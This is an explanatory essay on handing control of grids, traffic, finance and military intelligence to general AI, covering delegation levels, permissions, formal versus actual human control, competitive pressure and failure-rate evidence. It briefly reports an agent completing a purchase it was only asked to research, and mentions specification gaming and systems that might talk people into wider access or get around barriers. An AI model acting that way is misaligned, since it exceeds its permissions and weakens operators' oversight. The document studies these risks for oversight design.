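# Handing control of cities, utilities, finance and military intelligence to advanced general AI: where it is plausible and what oversight it needs

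## What it means to hand a sector to a general AI system

People come to harm or lose money if electricity, water supply, city traffic, payments or financial markets stop for long. States would say the same of military intelligence. People run these services from control rooms, trading floors and operations centres, though much of the work is already automated. As AI systems have become more capable, engineers, regulators and AI researchers have begun to ask which of these jobs AI could take over, and what would have to be in place before it could be trusted with them.

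Handing over a sector means letting an AI system make the decisions that keep the service running, across most of the sector's functions, so people no longer decide the outcomes themselves. Buying an AI product is a much smaller step. When a grid company uses a model to forecast tomorrow's demand, it hands over only the forecasting, and its engineers still decide which lines stay in service. Many arrangements lie between that and full control, and people who argue about "AI running the grid" often have different ones in mind.

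### General and narrow systems

A general AI system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most of the cognitive tasks a skilled person does, across fields, without being rebuilt for each one. Definitions vary, and METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that tests AI systems, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every skilled one. METR uses the term only for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects lasting months.

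*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper about future arms races, gave an early definition of general AI as systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Its examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The definition depended on whether a system could replace people in these jobs, not on whether it was conscious or resembled a brain. Gubrud also thought that weapons development had been slower during the Cold War because workers and soldiers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating nanotechnology that never arrived, but this point is still relevant because an organisation that replaces its people also loses their ability to object.

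OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" conflates what a system can do with what its owners let it do, and the two can differ widely. A protective relay on a power line isn't intelligent, but it opens a circuit breaker by itself within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. A general AI system that only answers questions has no authority to act, however capable it is.

Utilities, banks and armies have so far used mostly narrow AI. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) describes a narrow system as one that handles the task its developers trained it for but cannot transfer that skill to an unfamiliar environment. The energy industry has decades of experience with such systems, according to *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, a US energy laboratory. The first were expert systems, which imitated a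 specialist through if-then rules. Next came machine learning on features that engineers picked by hand, and then deep learning, in which the network finds the features itself but still serves one task. Foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, are the first that one developer can train once and many users can apply to different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes narrow AI used for forecasting and for real-time recommendations to operators. A bank's fraud model that scores card payments is also narrow, as is an army's image classifier that marks vehicles in aerial photographs.

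Engineers can compare a demand forecast with actual demand the next day and measure the error in megawatts. A general system could read the alarm log in the morning, draft a switching plan at noon and rewrite control software in the afternoon, so how it might fail depends on what people ask it to do and what they connect it to. The academic literature was slow to address these specifics. In an August 2020 search, McLean and colleagues found 16 peer-reviewed articles on the risks of AGI, and only three stated what the system would be doing. The rest discussed AGI in the abstract, which is little help to someone deciding whether to let such a system control a substation.

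### How much authority the system has

The delegation level of an AI system is the amount of authority it has to act. Take a grid control room on a windy morning. Forecasts show that by three o'clock one transmission line will carry more current than it safely can, a condition that engineers call congestion. Operators can often relieve it by changing the connections inside a substation so that the power takes another route. An AI system could take part in four ways:

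1. It advises. The system proposes several reconfigurations, and an operator picks one, or none, and has colleagues carry it out.
2. It acts after approval. The system prepares the switching commands and sends them once an operator confirms.
3. It acts under supervision, with a human veto. The system announces what it will do and does it two minutes later unless an operator stops it.
4. It acts unsupervised. The system switches and keeps a log, which people read afterwards.

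Moving from approval to veto changes what happens when the operator is busy. A system that needs approval waits for the operator to return, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead with the switching. Neither default is always safer, because an overloaded line may fail before the operator returns. The best-known scales of automation make finer distinctions. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels in 1978, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses six for driving automation.

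TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, uses an AI tool called GridOptions as an adviser. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes it as one of the first AI-based decision aids in a transmission control room. Two of the three authors work at TenneT. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and recommends ways to prevent congestion, with evidence for and against each. Operators choose what to do and implement it themselves. GridOptions is a narrow optimiser built for this one problem, and information flows only from the tool to the operator.

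Koster and his co-authors also sat with operators during two sessions and had them think aloud as they worked. The operators' reasoning depended heavily on how much time they had and how far they could trust the forecast. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but the weather forecasts disagree and it is too early to commit to a plan. In real time, the problem is clear but they have little time to act. Human approval can therefore mean a considered decision made the day before, or something close to a reflex during an outage. A grid company has to set the delegation level for each task and timeframe, because a single level for the whole control room would tell staff very little.

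Research already aims at full AI control of infrastructure. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on an EU-funded project, covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. It describes three levels: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and "trustworthy full AI-based control". The project has based its methods and tests on simulated networks, so bad decisions do not cut off anyone's electricity.

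An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions through software tools or machines. In late 2026 the best agents write and test software, operate websites and office programs, and can work on a technical task for hours with little help. They also sometimes overstep their instructions, and in 2026 some did so with serious consequences. Language models have also entered grid work as assistants. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents eGridGPT, a language model for grid operations, and a companion tool that applies AI to control-room alarms. No government or company has publicly handed a whole sector to a general AI system. An undisclosed handover is harder to rule out in military intelligence than in electricity, because armies disclose little about how they work.

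### Context, affordances and permissions

A delegation level specifies who has the final say before the system acts, but not what the system can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies how people could lose control of advanced AI, address this by describing each deployment by its external features. They do so because experts disagree about which abilities would let an AI system escape human control and how strong those abilities would have to be, whereas the owner of a deployment can already see and change what the system connects to.

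Handing a sector to a general AI system can be described by three features: the deployment context, the system's affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what the system is used for and the environment in which people use it. An affordance is a means of affecting the world that is available to the system, such as a control interface or a bank account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, usually within limits. A system with access to a social media site has an affordance, and if its owner lets it read posts but not publish them, its permission is narrower than that affordance. A system may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case the permission has no effect.

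A system's context includes both the environment it operates in and what it is used for. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same army, one that transcribes archive documents and one inside a targeting system. They call only the second high-stakes, a term they reserve for contexts where a malfunction would probably do severe damage and where complexity and short response times make it likely to spread. The environments they single out are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. They would refuse some uses whatever the benefits, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

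In a utility, the most important powers an AI system could be given are over operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and move physical equipment such as valves, pumps and breakers. A fault there can flood a street or burn out a transformer. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all, treats AI in these systems as both useful and risky. The risks it lists include models of the process that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. For example, a model that learned how a pumping station behaved can become inaccurate after the utility replaces the pumps.

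The same general model can sit anywhere in a grid company, and the table follows it through three jobs.

| Job | Affordances | Permissions | What a serious error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search old fault reports | A copy of the archive | Read | An engineer loses an afternoon |
| Draft switching plans | Live grid readings and a plan editor | Read, save drafts | A bad plan reaches an operator, who may or may not catch it |
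| Operate breakers | The control interface to the substations | Open and close breakers in one region | Customers lose power, perhaps outside the region too |

The model is the same in every row, so a question like "is this model safe for the grid?" is hard to answer until somebody says which row they mean.

Stix and colleagues show how to limit what a deployed AI system can access and do, using the example of an assistant that answers a user's email. It starts with access to the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files, and may read, send and delete messages and download attachments. Two of these permissions are unnecessary. The assistant can reply to email without the internet, and it can clear the inbox by archiving messages instead of deleting them, so nothing is permanently lost. File access is harder to limit safely, because the assistant could attach any file it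 can open. The owner can confine it to one folder that only the user fills, or require approval before anything is sent. The same exercise works for an assistant that drafts switching plans. It needs grid readings and somewhere to save a draft. It does not need the internet or the ability to create accounts or manage passwords, which would let it widen its own access.

A limit that exists only in the system's instructions is weak. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent Operator completed a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible actions. The agent was able to pay, so only its training could have stopped it. Taking away its access to the credit card would have been a stronger limit. For a circuit breaker, the equivalent is an independent limiter, a simple and separately verified system that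 blocks any AI command outside fixed bounds.

Stix and colleagues concede the approach's main weaknesses. Every restriction makes the system less useful, so owners will come under economic and strategic pressure to loosen it. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant them more access, or find a way around the barriers. The pressure to loosen restrictions seems the more immediate problem, because it doesn't require the system to outwit anyone. After a year of good switching plans, for example, a manager will want to know why someone still has to type them in.

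### Formal and actual control

The hardest case is easy to miss in the middle row of the table. Suppose the AI system only drafts plans and the operators keep all authority, but they accept 99% of what it recommends. The operators have formal control, meaning the right to decide under the company's rules and the law. Actual control belongs to whoever's judgement determines what happens on the grid, and the 99% acceptance rate doesn't show who that is.

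Some invented numbers show why. In each of three control rooms the system makes 1,000 recommendations and the operators reject ten.

- In one room, ten recommendations were wrong, and the operators caught all ten.
- In another, fifty were wrong. The operators caught ten, and forty bad plans went through.
- In the last, fifty were wrong and the operators rejected ten more or less at random, so nearly all fifty went through.

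All three rooms report the same acceptance rate. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the chance that operators reject a wrong one and *f* the chance that they reject a sound one. Then

acceptance rate = 1 − *e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

and very different values of *d* fit the same total. If *d* is no higher than *f*, the operators' review adds nothing, however seriously they take it. It does not help that *e* is hard to observe. Grid operators plan so that the network survives the loss of any one component, and a plan that quietly uses up this margin looks perfectly good until a component fails.

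High acceptance may not be a warning sign, because operators may already have made the important choices before the recommendation appeared. In the working patterns that Koster and colleagues propose for future tools, the operator tells the system which region to work on, fixes the configuration of certain substations and weighs cost against risk, and the system computes plans within those terms. But someone still has to check whether operators choose those terms themselves or leave last month's settings in place, and whether a different choice would have changed the plan.

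Observing how often operators disagree with the system would give better evidence that they still decide. Trainers can plant faulty recommendations in a simulator and count how many faulty and how many sound ones the operators reject. On a sample of real cases, operators can write down their own plan before they see the system's. Reviewers can then check whether the system's plan is always chosen when the two differ, and whether anyone can explain why. They can also time approvals, since an operator who approves a plan in four seconds has not reviewed it if checking it takes five minutes. Operators also need grid readings that do not come through the system, or they can only check its conclusions against data it supplied.

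The control room crew must also be able to refuse the AI system's advice, so they need a fallback mode, a tested way of running the service without the system. A crew that has not run a shift in that mode for two years may have the right to refuse the advice but no practical way to do so.

GridOptions should help because it presents evidence for and against several options instead of giving a single answer. Koster and colleagues see this as a guard against trusting the tool too much or too little. The design is sensible, but only a count of how many of the tool's errors operators reject would show that it works. That count would need repeating, because CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the network. Operators who catch the tool's errors in its first year, when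 they still remember planning by hand, could miss them in its fifth, even if the rules stay the same.

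## Why some sectors are more likely to be handed over than others

Most handovers begin with an owner who expects to gain something. A utility wants lower costs, a bank wants to decide faster than its competitors, and an army fears being slower than its enemy. Whether the owner goes ahead depends on the job as much as on the AI system, so predictions about "finance" or "the military" as a whole are usually too broad to be useful. Control can also pass to an AI system without a deliberate decision, when control room staff drift into accepting whatever their tool recommends.

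### The argument for handover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why owners would keep going once they had started. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind companies that give it up. They also point out that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human specialist takes years to train. Applied to a single service, the argument has four premises:

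1. The system can do the work.
2. The work already runs through software, so the owner can connect the system to it.
3. Whoever delegates gains speed, savings or an advantage over rivals.
4. Law and institutions permit it.

If all four hold, the owner will probably hand the work over eventually, but that doesn't mean the result would be safe.

People who have deployed agents have the best grounds for doubting that the system can do the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that reliability was their biggest problem. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake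 about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time.

Those systems date from 2025, and the arithmetic ignores an agent's ability to find and fix its own mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes how much further AI companies have gone in their own research. Agents now write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adds to its codebase. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Software is a favourable case, though, because an agent can run its code, see it fail and try again before anyone depends on it. A water company cannot undo a burst main and try again, and tests beforehand cover only some of the conditions a system will meet.

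Much of the work in power, finance and government is done on screens, but an interface built for staff is not a working connection for an AI system. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders between April and June 2026, and 72% named the lack of unified, accessible data as a barrier to wider use of agents, while 67% named the cost and complexity of integration (News Anyway, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*, 2026). Connecting AI to physical plant is harder still. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US government reports and other literature and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, partly because of fears that it would cause errors in critical equipment.

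In 2024, operators were already considering using AI to control energy infrastructure in real time, with people in the loop. Money and time can remove most obstacles to this. The exception is a control network that an operator has deliberately isolated. Crichton and colleagues recall that connecting infrastructure to networks let operators run it remotely but also gave attackers new ways in. An operator who isolates a control network for that reason will not want an AI vendor to connect it.

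The promised gains are harder to find in company profits. McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. It found that 80% felt more productive with AI, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). In some jobs the savings may never come. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that in critical domains, monitoring an AI system closely enough can cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

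Supporters of handover can answer that owners gain little because they have stopped halfway. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes staff 100 hours, and an AI system can do its part in almost no time. If the system does 50 of those hours, the job finishes twice as fast. If it does 90, the job finishes ten times as fast, and if it does 99, a hundred times. So the more of the job is automated, the more there seems to be to gain from automating the human tasks that remain. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

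This reasoning holds where the slow step is a person reading and approving, but not where it is digging a trench or holding a public consultation. Sectors also differ in how much competition they face. A trading firm that hesitates loses the trade to a competitor, whereas a water company usually has its district to itself and is constrained mainly by its budget.

The law may preserve only formal human control over a decision, even though it looks like the firmest barrier to handing that decision over. Statutes assign some decisions to particular people, such as the central bank committee that votes on interest rates or the judge who signs a search warrant, but they settle only who votes or signs. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a theory by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in which real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative.

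The wording of US federal rules can determine which AI uses need documented safeguards. The requirement covers "high-impact" AI, defined as AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) identified 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 under an earlier, broader definition but no longer flagged in 2025. They included machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. But a ranking can still determine which threats investigators read about first and which they don't reach that day.

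Legal limits keep a named person answerable, and that person can refuse. Pistillo and colleagues found that even inside AI companies, senior staff still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. They also found that agents have taken over less of the decision-making than of any other part of the work. So the law slows a formal handover much more than an actual one.

### Six criteria and six tasks

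Each premise holds for some tasks and fails for others. The objections suggest six features that make a handover more plausible:

- The AI system can read the data and send commands through existing software.
- The owner finds out quickly whether a decision was good.
- The work needs more speed or volume than human staff can supply.
- People can reverse the errors.
- The owner can lawfully delegate the authority.
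- Rivals will gain if the owner holds back.

Quick results and reversible errors matter because they let an owner start small, learn and pull back if necessary. Tomašev and colleagues include both among the task characteristics that should shape delegation. They classify deleting a database, sending an external email and executing a financial trade as irreversible, and want tighter limits on authority for such tasks than for drafting an email.

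The table applies the criteria to six tasks. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and a particular city or bank may differ.

| Task | Software access | Quick results | Speed or volume beyond staff | Reversible errors | Lawful to delegate | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-signal timing | Yes, where signals are networked | Yes, queues appear within minutes | Yes, hundreds of junctions | Mostly, but not a crash | Yes, within fixed safety rules | Low |
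| Protective relays on power lines | Yes | Yes, within a second | Yes, milliseconds | Partly: crews can re-energise a line but not a burnt-out transformer | Yes, already automatic | Low |
| Loan approval | Yes | No, defaults take months or years | Yes, thousands of applications | Partly: a bank can reconsider a refusal but may not recover a bad loan | Often, with duties such as explaining refusals | High |
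| Setting interest rates | For the data; the decision is a vote | No, effects take a year or more | No, a few meetings a year | Partly: the rate, but not lost jobs | No | Low |
| Imagery analysis | Yes | Sometimes; confirmation may never come | Yes, more images than analysts can view | Yes, until somebody acts on the label | Yes for analysis, much less for using force | High |
| Nuclear launch | Little, by design | No | Speed in a crisis, never volume | No | No | High in a crisis |

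An owner that lacks either software access or lawful authority cannot formally hand the task over, even if it does well in every other column, so the entries in a row should not be added up into a score.

Traffic signal timing is the best fit for handover. If a bad plan causes a queue, road sensors detect it and the city can restore the old plan. But a quick measurement can still mislead, because a system told to shorten queues of cars could do so by making pedestrians wait. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system exploits a loophole in its stated goal. Loan approval and imagery analysis involve many decisions and strong rivalry, but the owner may learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

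Interest rate decisions are among the least likely to be handed over. A committee that meets eight times a year would gain little from deciding faster, and economists argue for years about whether a given decision was correct. An AI system might still draft the forecasts the members read, which could give it a good deal of influence without any change in the law.

Relays act faster than any operator, yet they do not need general AI. A distance relay, a common type on transmission lines, measures voltage and current and divides the voltage by the current. A nearby fault makes the voltage collapse and the current surge, so the quotient falls sharply. If it drops below a set value, the relay trips the breaker. Engineers can define the whole task as a measurement and a threshold, then check the relay by feeding test currents into it. A language model would add delay and uncertainty to a calculation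 that already works. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which is thousands of times too slow for this job.

General AI could be useful for calculating a relay's settings before it has to act. When a utility adds a line, engineers have to recalculate these settings so that the relay nearest a fault acts first, which requires reading drawings, old studies and equipment manuals. The work takes days, and an engineer can check the answer before anyone loads it into a relay. Simple machines handle the fastest decisions best, so a need for speed is a poor guide to whether a task needs general AI.

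### When pressure outweighs caution

Reversibility predicts what a careful owner would do with no rival in sight. Rivals change the calculation. Suppose an owner delegates when

*g* + *r* > *p·L* + *c*

where *g* is the yearly gain from delegating, *r* is what the owner would lose each year by holding back while rivals delegate, *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* is the part of the loss that the owner would bear, and *c* is the cost of oversight.

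Competition and limited liability can each lead an owner to hand control to an AI system that is no safer than before, as an invented example shows. Delegating gains the owner $4 million a year, but oversight costs $1 million a year and there is a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected cost is $11 million a year, so an owner with no rivals keeps the human staff. If competitors then delegate and cut their prices, holding back costs the owner $8 million a year. This raises the benefit of delegating to $12 million, and the owner delegates. Limited liability can have the same effect without any rivals. If the owner would pay only $200 million of the disaster's cost and customers would bear the rest, the owner's expected cost falls to $3 million a year, which is less than the $4 million gain.

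Armed forces face an extreme version of this, because they may believe that falling behind means losing a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control through a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, each saving time or money. Each step is hard to reverse, because once a country's defence depends on automated systems, removing them would put the country at risk.

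Once a country's defence depends on automated systems, removing them would put the country at risk, so each step towards automation is hard to reverse.

This pressure is most dangerous in nuclear launch, where an error would be hardest to reverse. A leader might have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and a government that fears losing its arsenal before it can order a launch has a motive to automate the order. Stix and colleagues would rule out this use whatever its benefits, but a government that held back alone would fear a faster enemy just as much. An agreement that binds both sides could reduce that fear, provided each could check that the other complied.

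Public bodies without market rivals feel some of this pressure too. In a survey of 810 public-sector IT staff in the US and Britain, 35% said their organisations were loosening security or compliance restrictions to give AI access, according to MeriTalk's *Survey Finds AI Governance Gaps Across Federal, State, and Local Governments*. SolarWinds, which paid for the survey, sells monitoring software and benefits from such findings, but they match what Stix and colleagues expected of owners under economic pressure.

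### Narrow tools or a general system

Narrow tools can handle the signals, relays, credit scoring and much of the image labelling, and the other two tasks in the table are decisions that states reserve for people. This is a reason to doubt that general AI will take over whole sectors. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, question whether general systems are desirable. Specialised systems often use less energy, and their limited scope makes them easier to explain, monitor and regulate. For example, an engineer can list every input and permitted output of a signal controller, but not of a model that accepts any sentence.

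The best argument that narrow tools are not enough concerns jobs that cross functions. Suppose a river rises overnight in a city with good narrow tools. The grid tool proposes cutting power to a low-lying district to protect a substation, but this would stop the pumps that keep the hospital road dry. The traffic tool has no flood data and sends evacuating cars down the same road. Each tool has solved its own problem correctly, but somebody still has to notice the conflict, read the hospital's message about its generator fuel and decide which loss to accept.

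Engineers could connect the tools to each other, but eight tools make 28 pairs, and for each pair someone would have to predict which facts matter. A general system could read the reports in ordinary language and combine them without an interface designed for that particular flood. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) makes a similar case for agents in administration, where workflows cross departments, but accepts that simpler automation sometimes fits better.

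But emergency coordination does badly on several of the six criteria. Serious floods are rare, nobody can measure what a different plan would have achieved, and a late evacuation can cost lives. This favours using a general system as an adviser. It gathers the reports and points out conflicts, the emergency manager chooses, and narrow tools with independent limiters operate the equipment. Pan and colleagues describe teams that already combine models in this way, pairing a general reasoning model with specialised chemistry models.

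Cost could still favour general systems where narrow ones would be safer. A narrow tool needs data and specialists for each task. A small utility may have neither, but it can rent a general model straight away. Crichton and colleagues found that infrastructure operators differ widely in resources, so those least able to check a general system may have the strongest reason to buy one. In the SolarWinds survey, 43% of US federal respondents said their organisation actively enforced an AI governance framework, compared with 19% in state and local government.

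### How far firms and governments have gone

Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to early May 2026. Older Census figures are not a fair baseline because the bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Large firms use AI more, so the share rises from 18% to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights firms by employment.

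Most of this AI use is far from handing over control. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the same research, reports that 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to augment workers' tasks. Manufacturing, retail and wholesale lag behind information, finance and professional services in AI use, and firms use AI least in functions such as production, distribution and sourcing.

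Agents have spread fastest in large companies. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Agents are mostly used for office work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents had scaled agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. Deloitte counted only companies with several agents working together at scale and found 15%, many of which had chosen low-risk uses with low returns. Of the business leaders Deloitte surveyed, 61% expected agents to run most of their processes with little or no human involvement by 2030, but only 16% said their processes were ready for that.

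Governments have handed over less than they have announced. The United Arab Emirates plans to move 50% of its government sectors, services and operations to autonomous agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Its first four agents work on procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to the office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects*. The World Economic Forum, with the consultancy Capgemini, rated 70 government functions and judged that half combine significant potential with manageable complexity. Appointment management, document validation and public information lead the list, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*. Mistakes in these three functions are usually easy to correct.

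US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, more than double the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings puts the rise at 69%. The list covers every kind of AI, not only agents. Of the uses with a stated stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet deployed. Brookings, drawing on interviews, cites scarce technical staff and a risk-averse culture as obstacles. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports a survey of federal technology executives, sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 15% said their agencies had implemented agents and 53% said they were exploring or piloting them. It also describes agents that handle requests at the US tax authority. Their vendor says they will not pay out money or make final decisions.

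AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI, and their work meets most of the criteria unusually well. It consists largely of software, tests give quick results, and the companies fear that a rival's early lead could become permanent. This pressure has led them to hand over checking as well. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and that people read about 50 of them.

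## How much evidence a deployment needs before it is trusted

Whether 50 records out of 100,000 are enough depends on what the agents could damage. An owner needs far more evidence before letting an AI system open circuit breakers than before letting it search old fault reports. Trust here means justified reliance, which is relying on a system for a stated task, in a stated environment and at a stated delegation level, with evidence good enough for that use. A system that has advised a control room well for a year has earned trust as an adviser in that room. That year is much weaker evidence of how it would operate the breakers itself, because the operators were filtering out its mistakes.

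### Failure rates that engineers accept

Engineers already have numerical targets for automatic equipment whose failure could kill people. Many industries take theirs from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard. For equipment that works continuously, the standard has four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted dangerous failures per hour. A fault that stops a machine safely does not count as dangerous. Engineers pick the level after assessing how bad an accident would be and what other protection exists.

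The table also lists how long one system would have to run without a dangerous failure before its engineers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it met the looser end of each range.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
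| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

A failure rate that is tiny for one machine can add up across the thousands a country may install. Suppose a country puts the same controller in 1,000 substations, which together run 8.76 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour per controller, it should expect about 88 a year, and at 10⁻⁸, about one every 11 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a similar calculation for airliners, in which a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

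IEC 61508 covers equipment that protects people from harm, so its targets do not apply to every AI system in a utility. If an AI assistant only drafts switching plans, for example, an operator still controls the breaker. But if an AI system's command could cause an accident with nothing in between to stop it, its owner would need to meet targets like these.

### What failure-free running proves

The years in the table follow from a short derivation. Let *λ* be the unknown chance of a dangerous failure in any one hour, and assume that it stays constant and that the hours are independent. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is then

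(1 − *λ*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*λn*)

If *λ* were high, a long clean run would be unlikely. The 95% limit is the value of *λ* at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *λ* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three states that if a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ therefore takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years for one system running continuously. IEC (2000) gives the same formula in part 7 of the standard, along with 4.6/*n* for 99% confidence. The standard's table requires ten times as many hours at each level, because it is based on the stricter end of each level's range of failure rates.

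Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion of the software who watches it run for a time *t*₀ without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is only one in two, though the chance of another month without a failure is 12/13, or about 92%. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the software could be more confident, but most of that confidence would have to come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who expects a million hours without a failure after testing for 1,000 hours must have expected about a million before the test began.

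A supplier's track record is one possible reason, but a weaker one than it seems. If a development method has produced *n* good systems and no bad ones, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next is good, which is only 90% after eight successes.

Fixing faults as they appear also improves reliability less over time, because the frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can be confident in the repaired version.

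AI developers make this much worse by replacing the whole model. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements in December 2025 and published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 nine months later, with several versions in between. A utility that installed each release would never collect a year of operating hours on any of them. The harness, the software that connects a model to its task, can also affect performance. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of abstract puzzles with a neutral harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. An engineer who changes the harness should therefore treat the result as a new system.

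### Why parallel copies help less than they seem to

An owner can collect operating hours faster by running many copies. A thousand copies running for 300 hours each produce 300,000 hours in under two weeks. IEC allows engineers to combine hours from several sites only if the software versions are identical, the inputs are similar and the sites have an effective system for reporting failures.

Adding up the copies' hours makes sense only if the copies are identical, which means they share all their faults. But they may also share their operating conditions. Under the rule of three, an hour counts as new evidence only if its conditions are a fresh draw from those the system will meet in service. If all thousand copies run during the same mild fortnight in August, the owner has tested only one fortnight of weather and has learned nothing about how the system handles ice on the lines. Copies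 that fail together also do more damage than copies that fail one by one, which matters most when several sectors depend on the same model.

Simulation can test a system over a thousand winters without the wait. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject eighteen years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that faster machines had made very long tests feasible, but questioned whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. For example, if nobody has programmed a frozen valve into the simulator, the system will not encounter one even in ten million simulated hours.

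Using two different AI systems to check each other helps, though less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. In experiments with separately written programs for the same job, reliability improved much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every program, so when one fails on an input, the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

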